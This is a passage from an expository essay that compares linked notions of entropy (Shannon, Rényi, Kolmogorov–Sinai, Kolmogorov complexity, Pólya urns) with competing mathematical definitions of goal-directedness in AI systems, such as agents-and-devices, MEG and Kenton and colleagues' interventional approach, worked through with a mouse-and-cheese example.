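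This linking theorem depends on a map between the two input objects, which divides the histogram by the number of throws. It also requires large numbers and a particular way of counting. For example, two distinguishable particles that can each occupy any of three places have nine possible arrangements. Two identical bosons, such as photons, have six, since swapping them changes nothing. Two identical fermions, such as electrons, have three, since they also can't share a place. Korbel takes the logarithm of the count in each case and gets three different formulas, of which only the one for distinguishable particles has Shannon's form.

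The Gibbs entropy already has Shannon's form, since it applies to a probability density over microstates. It matches the thermodynamic entropy of an ideal gas up to a constant, but Frigg and Werndl say that in general physicists can establish the match only case by case. When an isolated gas spreads through the box, its thermodynamic entropy rises, but the laws of mechanics keep its Gibbs entropy constant. To get an entropy that can rise, Gibbs averaged the density over small cells.

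### Entropies of a rule for change

A dynamical system consists of a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next. For example, the states could be the points on a circle of circumference 1, each identified by its distance around the circle from a marked spot. The rule, which involves no chance, doubles that distance at each step, going round again if necessary. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4.

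The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy applies to a measure-preserving transformation, which is such a rule together with probabilities for regions of the space, where applying the rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling preserves the probabilities that give each arc its share of the circle. To calculate the entropy, one divides the circle into a finite number of cells and records which cell the point is in at each step. If the cells are two half circles labelled 0 and 1, the record is the sequence of binary digits of x. All 2ⁿ records of length n are equally likely, so their Shannon entropy is n bits, or 1 bit per step.

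The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the highest long-run rate that any finite division can approach. Dividing the circle into quarters gives n + 1 bits for n steps, which is still 1 bit per step in the long run, and no other division does better. A rule that turns the circle by a fixed angle has zero entropy. Frigg and Werndl report that Kolmogorov expected this quantity to separate the deterministic systems of science, which would produce no information, from random processes. Some systems that obey Newton's laws surprisingly turned out to have positive entropy.

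This definition uses the Shannon entropy, so the two are linked by construction. The map is the division into cells, which turns the rule and its probabilities into a distribution over strings.

Topological entropy does not use probabilities. One covers the space with open regions, which may overlap, and records which regions a point could be in at each of n steps. One then finds the smallest number of region sequences that together account for every starting point. The topological entropy is the rate at which the logarithm of this number grows with n, for the cover that maximizes this rate. For the doubling rule, the number grows like 2ⁿ, so the topological entropy is 1 bit per step.

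A theorem called the variational principle states that the topological entropy is the least upper bound of the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropies for all the probabilities that the rule preserves. The theorem holds when the rule is continuous and the space is compact, as the circle is. A space is compact if any collection of open regions that covers it includes a finite number that also cover it.

The doubling rule preserves many assignments of probability. For example, it preserves the one obtained by choosing the binary digits of x with tosses of a coin, whatever the coin's bias. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is then the Shannon entropy of one toss, which is 0.469 bits if the coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit, the topological entropy, if the coin is fair. The topological entropy is therefore an upper bound on the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, but it does not determine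 the value for a particular bias.

Despite this theorem, Frigg and Werndl deny that the two entropies mean similar things. The formulas look alike, but overlapping regions are not mutually exclusive alternatives, so the topological entropy can't be interpreted as the information gained by learning which alternative is true. They find no other entropy with a similar interpretation. A theorem can therefore give the exact relation between two values without showing that they measure the same property.

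### The complexity of one string

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The choice of programming language matters little, because switching between two general-purpose languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits.

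Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe entropy and complexity as "functions defined on different spaces". Kolmogorov wanted a measure for individual objects. He thought the probabilistic definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but did not see how to apply it to a single novel. The two measures can differ greatly, since a source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are.

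They come together on average. For any computable distribution P, which is one whose probabilities a program can calculate, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the bounds

H(P) ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates P, and c is a constant that does not depend on P. The programs must be self-delimiting, so that no program is the beginning of another. The lower bound holds because the shortest programs then form a code for the outcomes, and Shannon proved that no such code has an average length below the entropy. For the upper bound, one can print x with a program that contains a description of P followed by a codeword for x of about −log₂ P(x) bits.

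The term K(P) can be large. Suppose the two messages are equally likely, unrelated random strings of a million bits each. The entropy is 1 bit and the expected complexity is about a million bits. The bounds still hold, but only because any description of P must include both messages, which takes about two million bits. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) also notes that the gap depends on the length of the shortest program for the distribution.

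For 1,000 tosses of the 0.9 coin, a short program can calculate P, so the expected complexity is not much above the entropy of 469 bits. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) adds that the excess per outcome goes to zero as the record gets longer. The Kolmogorov code is therefore close to optimal in the long run for every computable distribution, although it is not designed for any of them.

Brudno's theorem links the complexity of individual strings to Shannon entropy, without averaging over strings. It applies to ergodic systems, which do not split into parts that the rule never mixes. *Fiber entropy and algorithmic complexity of random orbits* (Zimmermann, 2021) gives a form of the theorem in which the states are divided into a finite number of cells and each starting state produces a string of symbols, as with the doubling rule. For almost every starting state, the string's complexity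 per symbol approaches the Shannon entropy per step for that division as the string grows.

With the doubling rule and two half circles, the binary digits of almost every point therefore have a complexity of 1 bit per digit in the long run. One exception is 1/3, whose digits repeat 01 forever. A short program can print them, so their complexity per digit approaches zero. The same is true of every fraction, but the fractions together have probability zero.

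The theorem depends on both the choice of cells and the ergodic condition. According to *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (2008), Brudno noticed that taking the highest complexity over all finite divisions generally gives infinity for a single point, unless its path eventually repeats, because one can tailor the cells to that path so that it produces almost any sequence of symbols. The theorem avoids this by fixing the cells before choosing the point. Without ergodicity the theorem can fail. For the earlier mixed source, which is either a fair coin or a two-headed one, almost every record has a complexity of either 1 or 0 bits per toss, while the source's entropy is 0.5 bits per toss.

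Zimmermann considers the theorem remarkable because it connects two concepts of randomness that are defined very differently. *Brudno's theorem for Z^d (or Z^d_+) subshifts* (2015) extends the theorem to arrays of symbols in several dimensions and uses it to derive a variational principle in terms of complexity. So for these systems, theorems connect the complexity of single arrays with both the Kolmogorov–Sinai and the topological entropy.

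### Pólya urns and other processes with memory

All these links have conditions, and processes with memory show what happens when a common one, independence, fails. Thurner, Corominas-Murtra and Hanel (2017), in *The three faces of entropy for complex systems*, compare three notions:

- The information rate is the number of bits per symbol that one needs to encode a process.
- The extensive entropy is a quantity that grows in proportion to the size of a system, as thermodynamic entropy does.
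- The maximum-entropy notion is the function one maximises to predict the most likely histogram.

Dice illustrate the maximum-entropy notion. If we know only that five throws average 3.8, then 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 is a better guess than 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, because the first set can occur in 120 orders and the second in only 5. When the throws are independent, all three notions lead to Shannon's formula.

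A Pólya urn contains balls of several colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds a fixed number of extra balls of the same colour, so each draw affects the chances on every later draw. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball and gains one extra ball each time, the chance of red is 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 after one red and 3/4 after two reds.

This changes which histograms are likely. In ten tosses of a fair coin, five heads are 252 times as likely as ten, because 252 sequences have five heads and only one has ten. The urn also has 252 sequences with five reds, but each has a probability of 1/2,772, while the single all-red sequence has a probability of 1/11. Since 252/2,772 is also 1/11, five reds are as likely as ten. Maximising the Shannon entropy would wrongly favour an even split for the urn.

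Korbel explains that the count of sequences still has Shannon's form, but reinforcement makes lopsided sequences more probable and cancels the count's main effect. The remaining terms are −Σ log pᵢ, which is the negative of the Burg entropy, and a term that depends on the urn's original contents and the strength of reinforcement. For the urn with one red and one blue ball, these terms cancel too.

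Thurner and colleagues find that the other two notions also change when one colour comes to win almost every draw, so that all three have different formulas. The total number of bits needed to encode the draws then grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws, so the information rate falls to zero. The number of likely sequences grows as a power of the number of draws rather than exponentially, so its logarithm is no longer proportional to the size of the system. The extensive entropy then takes a form related to the Tsallis entropy.

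This three-way split does not hold in the ordinary urn. Korbel points out that the proportions there settle at values that depend on early draws, and that a winner-takes-all process requires a colour's chance of being drawn to grow faster than its share of the balls. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the final share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it settles at 90 per cent, later draws behave like tosses of the 0.9 coin. They take about 0.469 bits each to encode, and the number of likely sequences grows exponentially at the same rate. For such a run, the information rate and the extensive entropy still follow Shannon's formula, and only the maximum-entropy notion differs.

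In another of their examples, which doesn't depend on a winner, a ball bounces down a staircase, possibly skipping stairs, and starts again from a random stair whenever it reaches the bottom. If ten descents of a four-stair staircase touch each stair ten times, the ball must have touched every stair on every descent. Only one sequence fits, so the logarithm of the number of possible sequences is zero. Forty independent draws with the same histogram could come in about 5 × 10²¹ orders, and the histogram's Shannon entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four outcomes. The ball's next move depends only on its present stair, so these notions of entropy can differ even when a process has a very short memory.

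With independent draws, the same distribution governs every step, so it determines the number of bits needed for encoding, the number of likely sequences and the most likely histogram. If draws depend on history, no single distribution need determine all three. Thurner and colleagues conclude that one must say which concept of entropy one means before calculating it, and that using Shannon's formula for everything is "doomed to lead to confusion and nonsense". So entropy can be confusing after all, when people assume that these quantities are linked outside the conditions that guarantee the link.

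Entropy can sometimes still be linked to counting and to the most likely histogram when a process has memory. Hanel, Thurner and Gell-Mann (2014), in *How multiplicity determines entropy*, prove conditions under which the probability of a histogram still splits into a generalised count and a term for the constraints. Under these conditions, the logarithm of the count gives an entropy suited to the process, and maximising it under the constraints predicts the most likely histogram.

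Korbel advises choosing an entropy by the structure of the system, including its microscopic counting, dynamics and constraints. The shape of the observed distribution isn't enough, because different entropies can lead to the same distribution. For example, maximising the Shannon entropy with the ordinary average of the energy held fixed gives the exponential distribution that physicists expect in equilibrium, and so does maximising a Rényi entropy with a suitable exponential average held fixed. To choose between the two entropies, we have to know which average has a physical meaning in the system.

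### The corrected objection

The Rényi entropies all take the same kind of input, but entropies in general do not. A critic of the analogy therefore cannot object merely that one definition of goal-directedness takes a policy and another takes a causal model. A string and a measure-preserving transformation are at least as different, and Brudno's theorem connects the entropies defined on them. The critic has to argue that definitions of goal-directedness lack the maps and theorems that connect entropies with different inputs.

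A map from one entropy's input to another's may require information that neither input contains. For example, getting a string from a dynamical system requires a starting state and a division into cells as well as the rule. So it would be unfair to reject a link between definitions of goal-directedness just because it requires something extra, such as a set of environments in which to test the system. But the extra information has to be stated, because a different choice could change the result.

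A counterexample is better evidence for the critic than the lack of a proof, which is not enough on its own. Physicists do not know whether the thermodynamic and Boltzmann entropies match for interacting particles in general, and few of them regard entropy as confused for that reason. The source with two complex messages, however, proves that entropy alone puts no upper limit on expected complexity. Similarly, two systems with the same policy but different internal mechanisms could show that meeting a behavioural definition does not imply meeting an internal one without further conditions.

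Two definitions may be usefully linked even if there is a counterexample to the link in general. The bounds on expected complexity, for example, provide a useful link for distributions that are simple to describe. The objection is therefore strongest if the conditions that connect definitions of goal-directedness exclude the systems people most want to classify. The pluralist also needs more than a theorem, because the variational principle connects two entropies that Frigg and Werndl interpret quite differently.

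## Definitions of goal-directedness that take behaviour as input

Every behavioural definition of goal-directedness requires an observer to make assumptions about the environment and about what might count as a goal. The score it gives can depend on these assumptions as much as on the behaviour.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature and the system's physical make-up. The intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this contrast into a calculation. Describing a system as a device means specifying its responses directly. Describing it as an agent means specifying a goal and working out which responses would serve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as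 a device, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves for the go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because a full account of its responses would be a huge list of numbers, while its goal of winning at go takes a few words to state.

Their definition needs six inputs:

- an interaction history, which records what the system observed and what it did at each step
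- a model of the environment, which predicts what follows each action
- a class of goals, each with a utility function and a prior weight
- a class of devices, each with a prior weight
- a model of the mistakes that an agent makes
- a prior probability that the system is an agent, which they set at 1/2.

The output is the posterior probability that the system is an agent, meaning the probability after one takes the history into account.

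Write x for the observations and y for the actions. Each device d gives a probability d(y | x) to the actions that the system took. The device mixture is the weighted average of these probabilities:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

For agents, one first uses the environment model to find the best actions for each utility function u. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy model. At each step, the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so they average over all its values from 0 to 1. If there are always two actions, one of them best, and the system took the best one k times in T steps, the average is

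π_u(y | x) = 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The agent mixture is again a weighted average, this time over goals:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose the mouse from the opening example has ten trials, with the cheese on each side in five of them, and goes to the cheese four times out of five on each side. If the only goal in the class is to get the cheese, M_g is 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495. If the only device is one that moves at random, M_d is 1/1,024, and the mouse is an agent with probability 0.67. If the class of devices instead includes every rule that gives one probability of going left when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right, all equally weighted, M_d rises to 1/900 and the probability that the mouse is an agent falls slightly,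 to 0.65.

The choice of devices matters much more after 100 trials with the same proportions. The odds that the mouse is an agent are about 23 million to one against the random device, but only about 5 to 1 (a probability of 0.84) against the rules that react to the cheese's position, because a rule such as "usually go left when the cheese is on the left" predicts the mouse's behaviour almost as well as a goal does.

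Orseau and colleagues tested the definition by steering a triangle around a small grid with four balloons, and they allowed one goal for each balloon. The devices reacted only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each mixture assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Movement of the triangle | Devices | Agents | More probable |
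|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path gives odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The inefficient path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because no simple reactive rule predicts it well. A simple rule does predict the moves of the triangle that turned at walls, and the class contains no goal of avoiding walls, though one might describe the triangle as wanting to avoid them.

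On another path, the triangle changed targets before reaching the balloon it had been heading for. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1 and devices 64.5, so the triangle looked like a device. When the experimenters allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agents' score for the same path fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent.

To avoid picking the classes by hand, one could include every device that a program can describe and give more weight to shorter programs. But then the devices include a program that reads the description of any agent and imitates it. This program has a fixed length, so the odds in favour of an agent can never rise above a fixed limit, however long the history. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises slow programs. This creates the opposite problem, because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, and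 almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a utility function. The size of that penalty is a true parameter, because it can change while the inputs stay the same.

A change from one class of devices to another is harder to describe as a change of parameter, because the observer has to decide what a system without goals would be like. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) avoids that decision. It treats the intentional stance as optional, so one system generally has many interpretations as an agent, and contrasts this with an approach that assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

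Some behavioural definitions differ by little more than a change of scale. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from a complete policy instead of a history. It compares drawing a policy at random with drawing a reward function at random and taking a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that function. The score G is the probability of the observed policy under the second method divided by its probability under the first. If both methods are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the policy came from a reward function is G/(1 + G), so the score and this probability rank policies identically. Similarly, the Rényi and Tsallis entropies of a given order rank probability distributions identically.

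Xu and Rivera also found that the score depends on the environment. When they made the results of every action random, 10,000 reward functions produced optimal policies so varied that the most common one appeared only one to three times. In such an environment, optimal policies are hard to distinguish from random ones.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, MEG, needs no class of devices. Its inputs are:

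- a policy
- a causal model, which gives the probability of each situation and the effects of each action
- a choice of which variables in the model are decisions
- a utility function, or a class of them, such as all functions of some chosen target variables.

A utility function alone predicts only perfect behaviour, so to calculate MEG one also needs to know what an imperfect pursuit of it would look like. For each average utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it. Such a policy pursues the utility to that degree and is otherwise as random as possible. Call the set of all these policies Q. Then

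MEG(π) = max over q in Q of E_π[ Σ (log q(D | S) + log n_D) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, S is what the system observes before each decision, and n_D is the number of available actions. E_π is the average when the system follows its actual policy π. Log q measures how well q predicts an action, and adding log n_D subtracts the score of a uniformly random prediction. MEG for a class of utility functions is the highest value any function in the class gives.

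For a single decision, the policies in Q have a simple form:

q(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Z(s)

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy is random when the rationality parameter β is 0, and it approaches an optimal policy as β grows.

The earlier mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.6 (+1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it). The best prediction has β = ln 2, which assigns a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for a random prediction. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

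MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log n_D over all decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

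Their first proof of the lower limit was wrong. A reader pointed out in an online discussion that the average log-probability in the formula has no lower limit. A co-author agreed, said that the result was probably still true, and replaced the proof. In the new proof, the random policy always belongs to Q because it is the most random way to attain its own expected utility. It scores exactly zero as a prediction, so the maximum over Q cannot be less than zero.

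The same reader was concerned that the upper limit depends on there being only one optimal policy. The author replied that it should, because when many policies are optimal, a system is more likely to follow one by accident, so doing so is weaker evidence of a goal. If the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal, and none should get a high score.

Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it does not change MEG. Doubling the utilities, for example, halves the best β and does not change the predictions. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would not have this property. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 would improve the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, though the mouse and its goal would be the same.

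MEG is also zero when the decisions do not causally affect the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so Q contains only the random policy.

### Only the expected utility counts

For one decision with n possible actions, the definition reduces to a formula that contains an entropy. Averaging log q over the actions of the actual policy π gives

E_π[log q] = β E_π[U] − E[log Z]

As β changes, the slope of this expression is E_π[U] − E_q[U]. The prediction is therefore best when q and π have the same expected utility. Now average log q over the actions of q instead. The result is β E_q[U] − E[log Z], which is the same number, because the expected utilities match. But the average of log q over its own actions is minus the entropy of q. Hence

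MEG(π) = log n − H(q)

where q is the maximum-entropy policy with the same expected utility as π. If π is optimal, the equation holds in the limit as β goes to infinity.

So for a known utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right, has an overall success rate of 80 per cent. It therefore scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on both sides. MacDermott and colleagues derive the same slope for Markov decision processes, in which a system makes a series of decisions and each action affects the next situation. There too, the slope depends on the policy only through its expected utility.

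They tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of an optimal policy for each version.

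| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column falls because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. However, the score in that column rises again from three squares to four. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route well.

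The experimenters searched for that utility function by training a neural network, which can miss the best answer and so gives only a lower bound. In the row for one square, the last column is 34.3 and the middle one is 37.8, though the last should never be lower if the network can represent the true reward.

In the other experiment, the agent took random actions with probability ε. At ε = 0.1 it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At ε = 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and by ε = 0.7 both were close to zero. The drop from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 is large for a policy that is random only a tenth of the time. This is probably because a few random moves beside a cliff greatly reduce utility, and MEG for a known utility function depends only on the utility the policy achieves.

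### Changing the order

Replacing the Shannon entropy in the formula log n − H(q) with a Rényi entropy gives MEG an adjustable parameter, the order of the entropy. The policy, causal model, decision and utility function stay the same, and q is found as before. At order 2, the entropy for the 0.8 mouse is −ln(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.386 nats, so the score is 0.693 − 0.386 = 0.307. A random mouse still scores zero and a perfect one 0.693. This variant is an illustration, not a published measure.

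The order-2 score can also be interpreted using the probability that two independent draws match. This probability is 0.68 for q and 0.5 for random movement, and the score is the logarithm of their ratio. But the score no longer measures the average improvement in predicting the mouse's moves, which is what MEG was introduced to measure.

For one decision in one situation with a fixed utility function, changing the order cannot reverse the ranking of two policies that both do better than chance, because the better policy has a higher β and its q majorizes the other's. Changing the order can reverse comparisons between different utility functions. Suppose two systems each choose from four actions. The first has one good action and picks it with probability 0.7, while the second has two equally good actions and always picks one of them. The corresponding maximum-entropy policies are (0.7, 0.1,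 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which have the same entropies as the four-way draw and the fair coin compared earlier.

| System | Score with Shannon entropy | Score with order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the only good action 70 per cent of the time | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Always picks one of two good actions | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The system with two good actions is more goal-directed under the Shannon version and less goal-directed under the order-2 version. This disagreement is as harmless as the one between Rényi entropies, because both scores use the same inputs and we know why they differ. If there were several situations, we would also need a rule for averaging the order-2 entropy over them, as we do for conditional entropies.

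So a definition of goal-directedness can contain the kind of parameter that the analogy with entropy requires. But MEG and the agents-and-devices definition need different inputs, so they aren't the same formula with different parameter values.

### A link between the two definitions

The two definitions are still connected in a special case. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The odds M_g/M_d also measure evidence, so one can compare their logarithm, divided by the number of trials, with MEG.

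Suppose the random device is the only device in the class, and the mouse goes to the cheese in exactly 80 per cent of its trials. The evidence per trial is 0.07 nats after 10 trials, 0.17 after 100 and 0.189 after 1,000, approaching the mouse's MEG of 0.193. This happens because the logarithm of C(T, k), per trial, approaches the entropy of the mouse's choices, while the random device contributes log 2 per trial. The logarithm's limit follows from Stirling's approximation, which also connects Boltzmann's count with the Shannon entropy.

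This modest linking theorem holds only under strict conditions. If the devices include rules that react to the position of the cheese, the odds in favour of an agent are only about 16 to one after 1,000 trials. They keep growing, but so slowly that the evidence per trial approaches zero, while MEG stays at 0.193. The link can also fail if there are more than two actions, because an ε-greedy agent is equally likely to make any mistake, but a maximum-entropy policy is less likely to make mistakes that lose more utility.

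### The choice of variables

MEG can change greatly depending on which variables the utility function may use. If it can use the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the variables omit what a system is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low. Replacing a variable that has many values with a binary one can also change the score.

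For example, the mouse that does better on the left scores 0.19 if utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese. If utility may also depend on which side the cheese is on, a function that assigns much higher utility to cheese on the left than on the right predicts the mouse's behaviour better, and the score can get arbitrarily close to 0.36.

A similar problem came up in the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues. Some grids had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The language model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A utility function that rewards only a quick arrival at the goal ranks both routes equally, so it cannot predict this preference, but one that also rewards the key might.

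MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. They also prove that if the decisions can affect a target T only through other variables S, and S contains everything about the decisions that is relevant to T, then MEG for T is never higher than MEG for S. For example, if an agent's actions today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the distant outcome, but cannot use the theorem to tell which goal is the final one.

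### The distribution of situations

MEG also depends on how often each situation occurs. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always turns left, ignoring the cheese, succeeds half the time and scores zero. If the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, the same mouse, behaving in the same way, succeeds 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.37, almost twice as much as the mouse that follows the cheese with probability 0.8.

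Longer tasks allow more extreme cases. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies may be identical except for the action they take at the start. If that action leads them to different parts of the environment, their scores can differ by any amount.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" accepts this limitation, since MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the conditions that the model describes. The paper suggests that one might separate true goals from accidental ones by changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, and measuring MEG again, but leaves this to future work. For example, if the cheese were on the right more often, the mouse that always turns left would no longer succeed. A method that looked inside a system might identify its goals more reliably, but the paper judged in 2024 that behavioural measures were more practical.

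Recorded runs of a system are enough to estimate the average over its actual behaviour, but a behavioural measure also requires trying other policies in the environment to find what utility they would attain. MacDermott and colleagues expect this to be difficult in large environments.

### A mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition is too permissive, because it makes every agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. In their counterexample, the mouse searches a grid with no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so nobody can tell a search for cheese from random wandering.

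MEG itself does not have this consequence. It gives the mouse a score of zero, because the mouse's movements do not affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a note, but answer that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are correct, but this is a reasonable result for a measure of evidence, since no movement in an empty grid can show whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

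The example does reveal a limit of MEG. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of a grid without cheese may well be trying to find some, but MEG for getting cheese cannot distinguish it from a mouse with no interest in food. To tell them apart, one would have to put cheese in the grid and watch what each mouse does.

In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it moves. MEG is zero here, because all policies have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that whether it is zero depends on how one draws the causal model. The theorem about causal influence might not apply if the graph contains an arrow from the movement to the outcome, but the definition still gives zero.

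They raise a harder problem with two mice that compete for the same cheese. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the graph contains a loop, which the kind of causal model that MEG uses does not allow. Game-theoretic models can represent this situation, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Fixing one mouse's policy and treating it as part of the other's environment avoids the loop, but the score then depends on which mouse's policy is fixed.

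### Trying and succeeding

A system may try hard and still fail, like Ngo's poor chess player. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that MEG, which Everitt co-authored, and similar measures often equate goal-directedness with performance. The formula log n − H(q) supports this objection when the utility function is known, because the score depends on the policy only through its expected utility.

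They propose to measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average return, R₀ is the return from random actions, and R_c is the best return a system with the same abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and a score above 1 means someone has underestimated them.

If the 0.8 mouse has a perfect sense of smell, it could achieve a return of 1 but gets only 0.6, so its GD is 0.6. If its nose identifies the correct side only 80 per cent of the time, 0.6 is the best return it can achieve, so its GD is 1. Calculating GD therefore requires knowing what the mouse is able to do, which cannot be read from its record of finding cheese. GD and MEG differ in their inputs, not only in a parameter.

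Everitt and colleagues estimate abilities by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block. They use its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build, then compare this with the tower it actually builds. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 fell short of their own abilities on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

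MEG can allow for some limits on ability if the causal model includes them. If we add a variable for what the mouse smells, and the mouse always goes where the smell leads, then its behaviour is the only optimal policy for a mouse with that information. Its MEG rises from 0.19 to 0.69, though it finds the cheese no more often than before. An observed variable can represent limited senses, but it is less clear how one could represent a limited ability to plan or calculate.

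## Definitions that take interventions or internal states as input

A mouse that always turns right may be heading for cheese, or it may be unable to turn left. Interventional definitions distinguish the two cases by how the mouse behaves when someone changes its surroundings, while internal definitions depend on what goes on inside the mouse.

### The mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their definition with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it reaches the chosen square with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise ends up in the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. It cannot see the cheese before choosing, but over many trials it can learn where the cheese usually is.

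Going right gives an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gives 0.3. If someone changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two values swap. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left once it has learned of the change. It would also switch if q stayed at 0.9 and p fell to 0.25, because the ice would usually carry it the wrong way. If both changed, right would again be the better choice.

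The model contains object-level variables and mechanism variables. The object-level variables, which take a value in each trial, are the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U. Each has one mechanism variable, which governs how it depends on the variables that directly influence it. The number p is the mechanism for the position, q is the mechanism for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice.

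An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Putting the mouse in the left square in a single trial is an object-level intervention, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it. Changing q for all trials is an intervention on a mechanism. To find out how this affects the decision rule, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then records many choices.

### From experiments to agents

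Kenton and colleagues use the results of these interventions to draw a graph, and then use the graph to find the agents. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Find the arrows. For any two variables V and W, hold all the others fixed and vary W. If V changes, draw an arrow from W to V.
2. Mark the terminal arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if the mechanism of V still responds when W no longer affects any other object-level variable, but stops responding when V no longer affects any.
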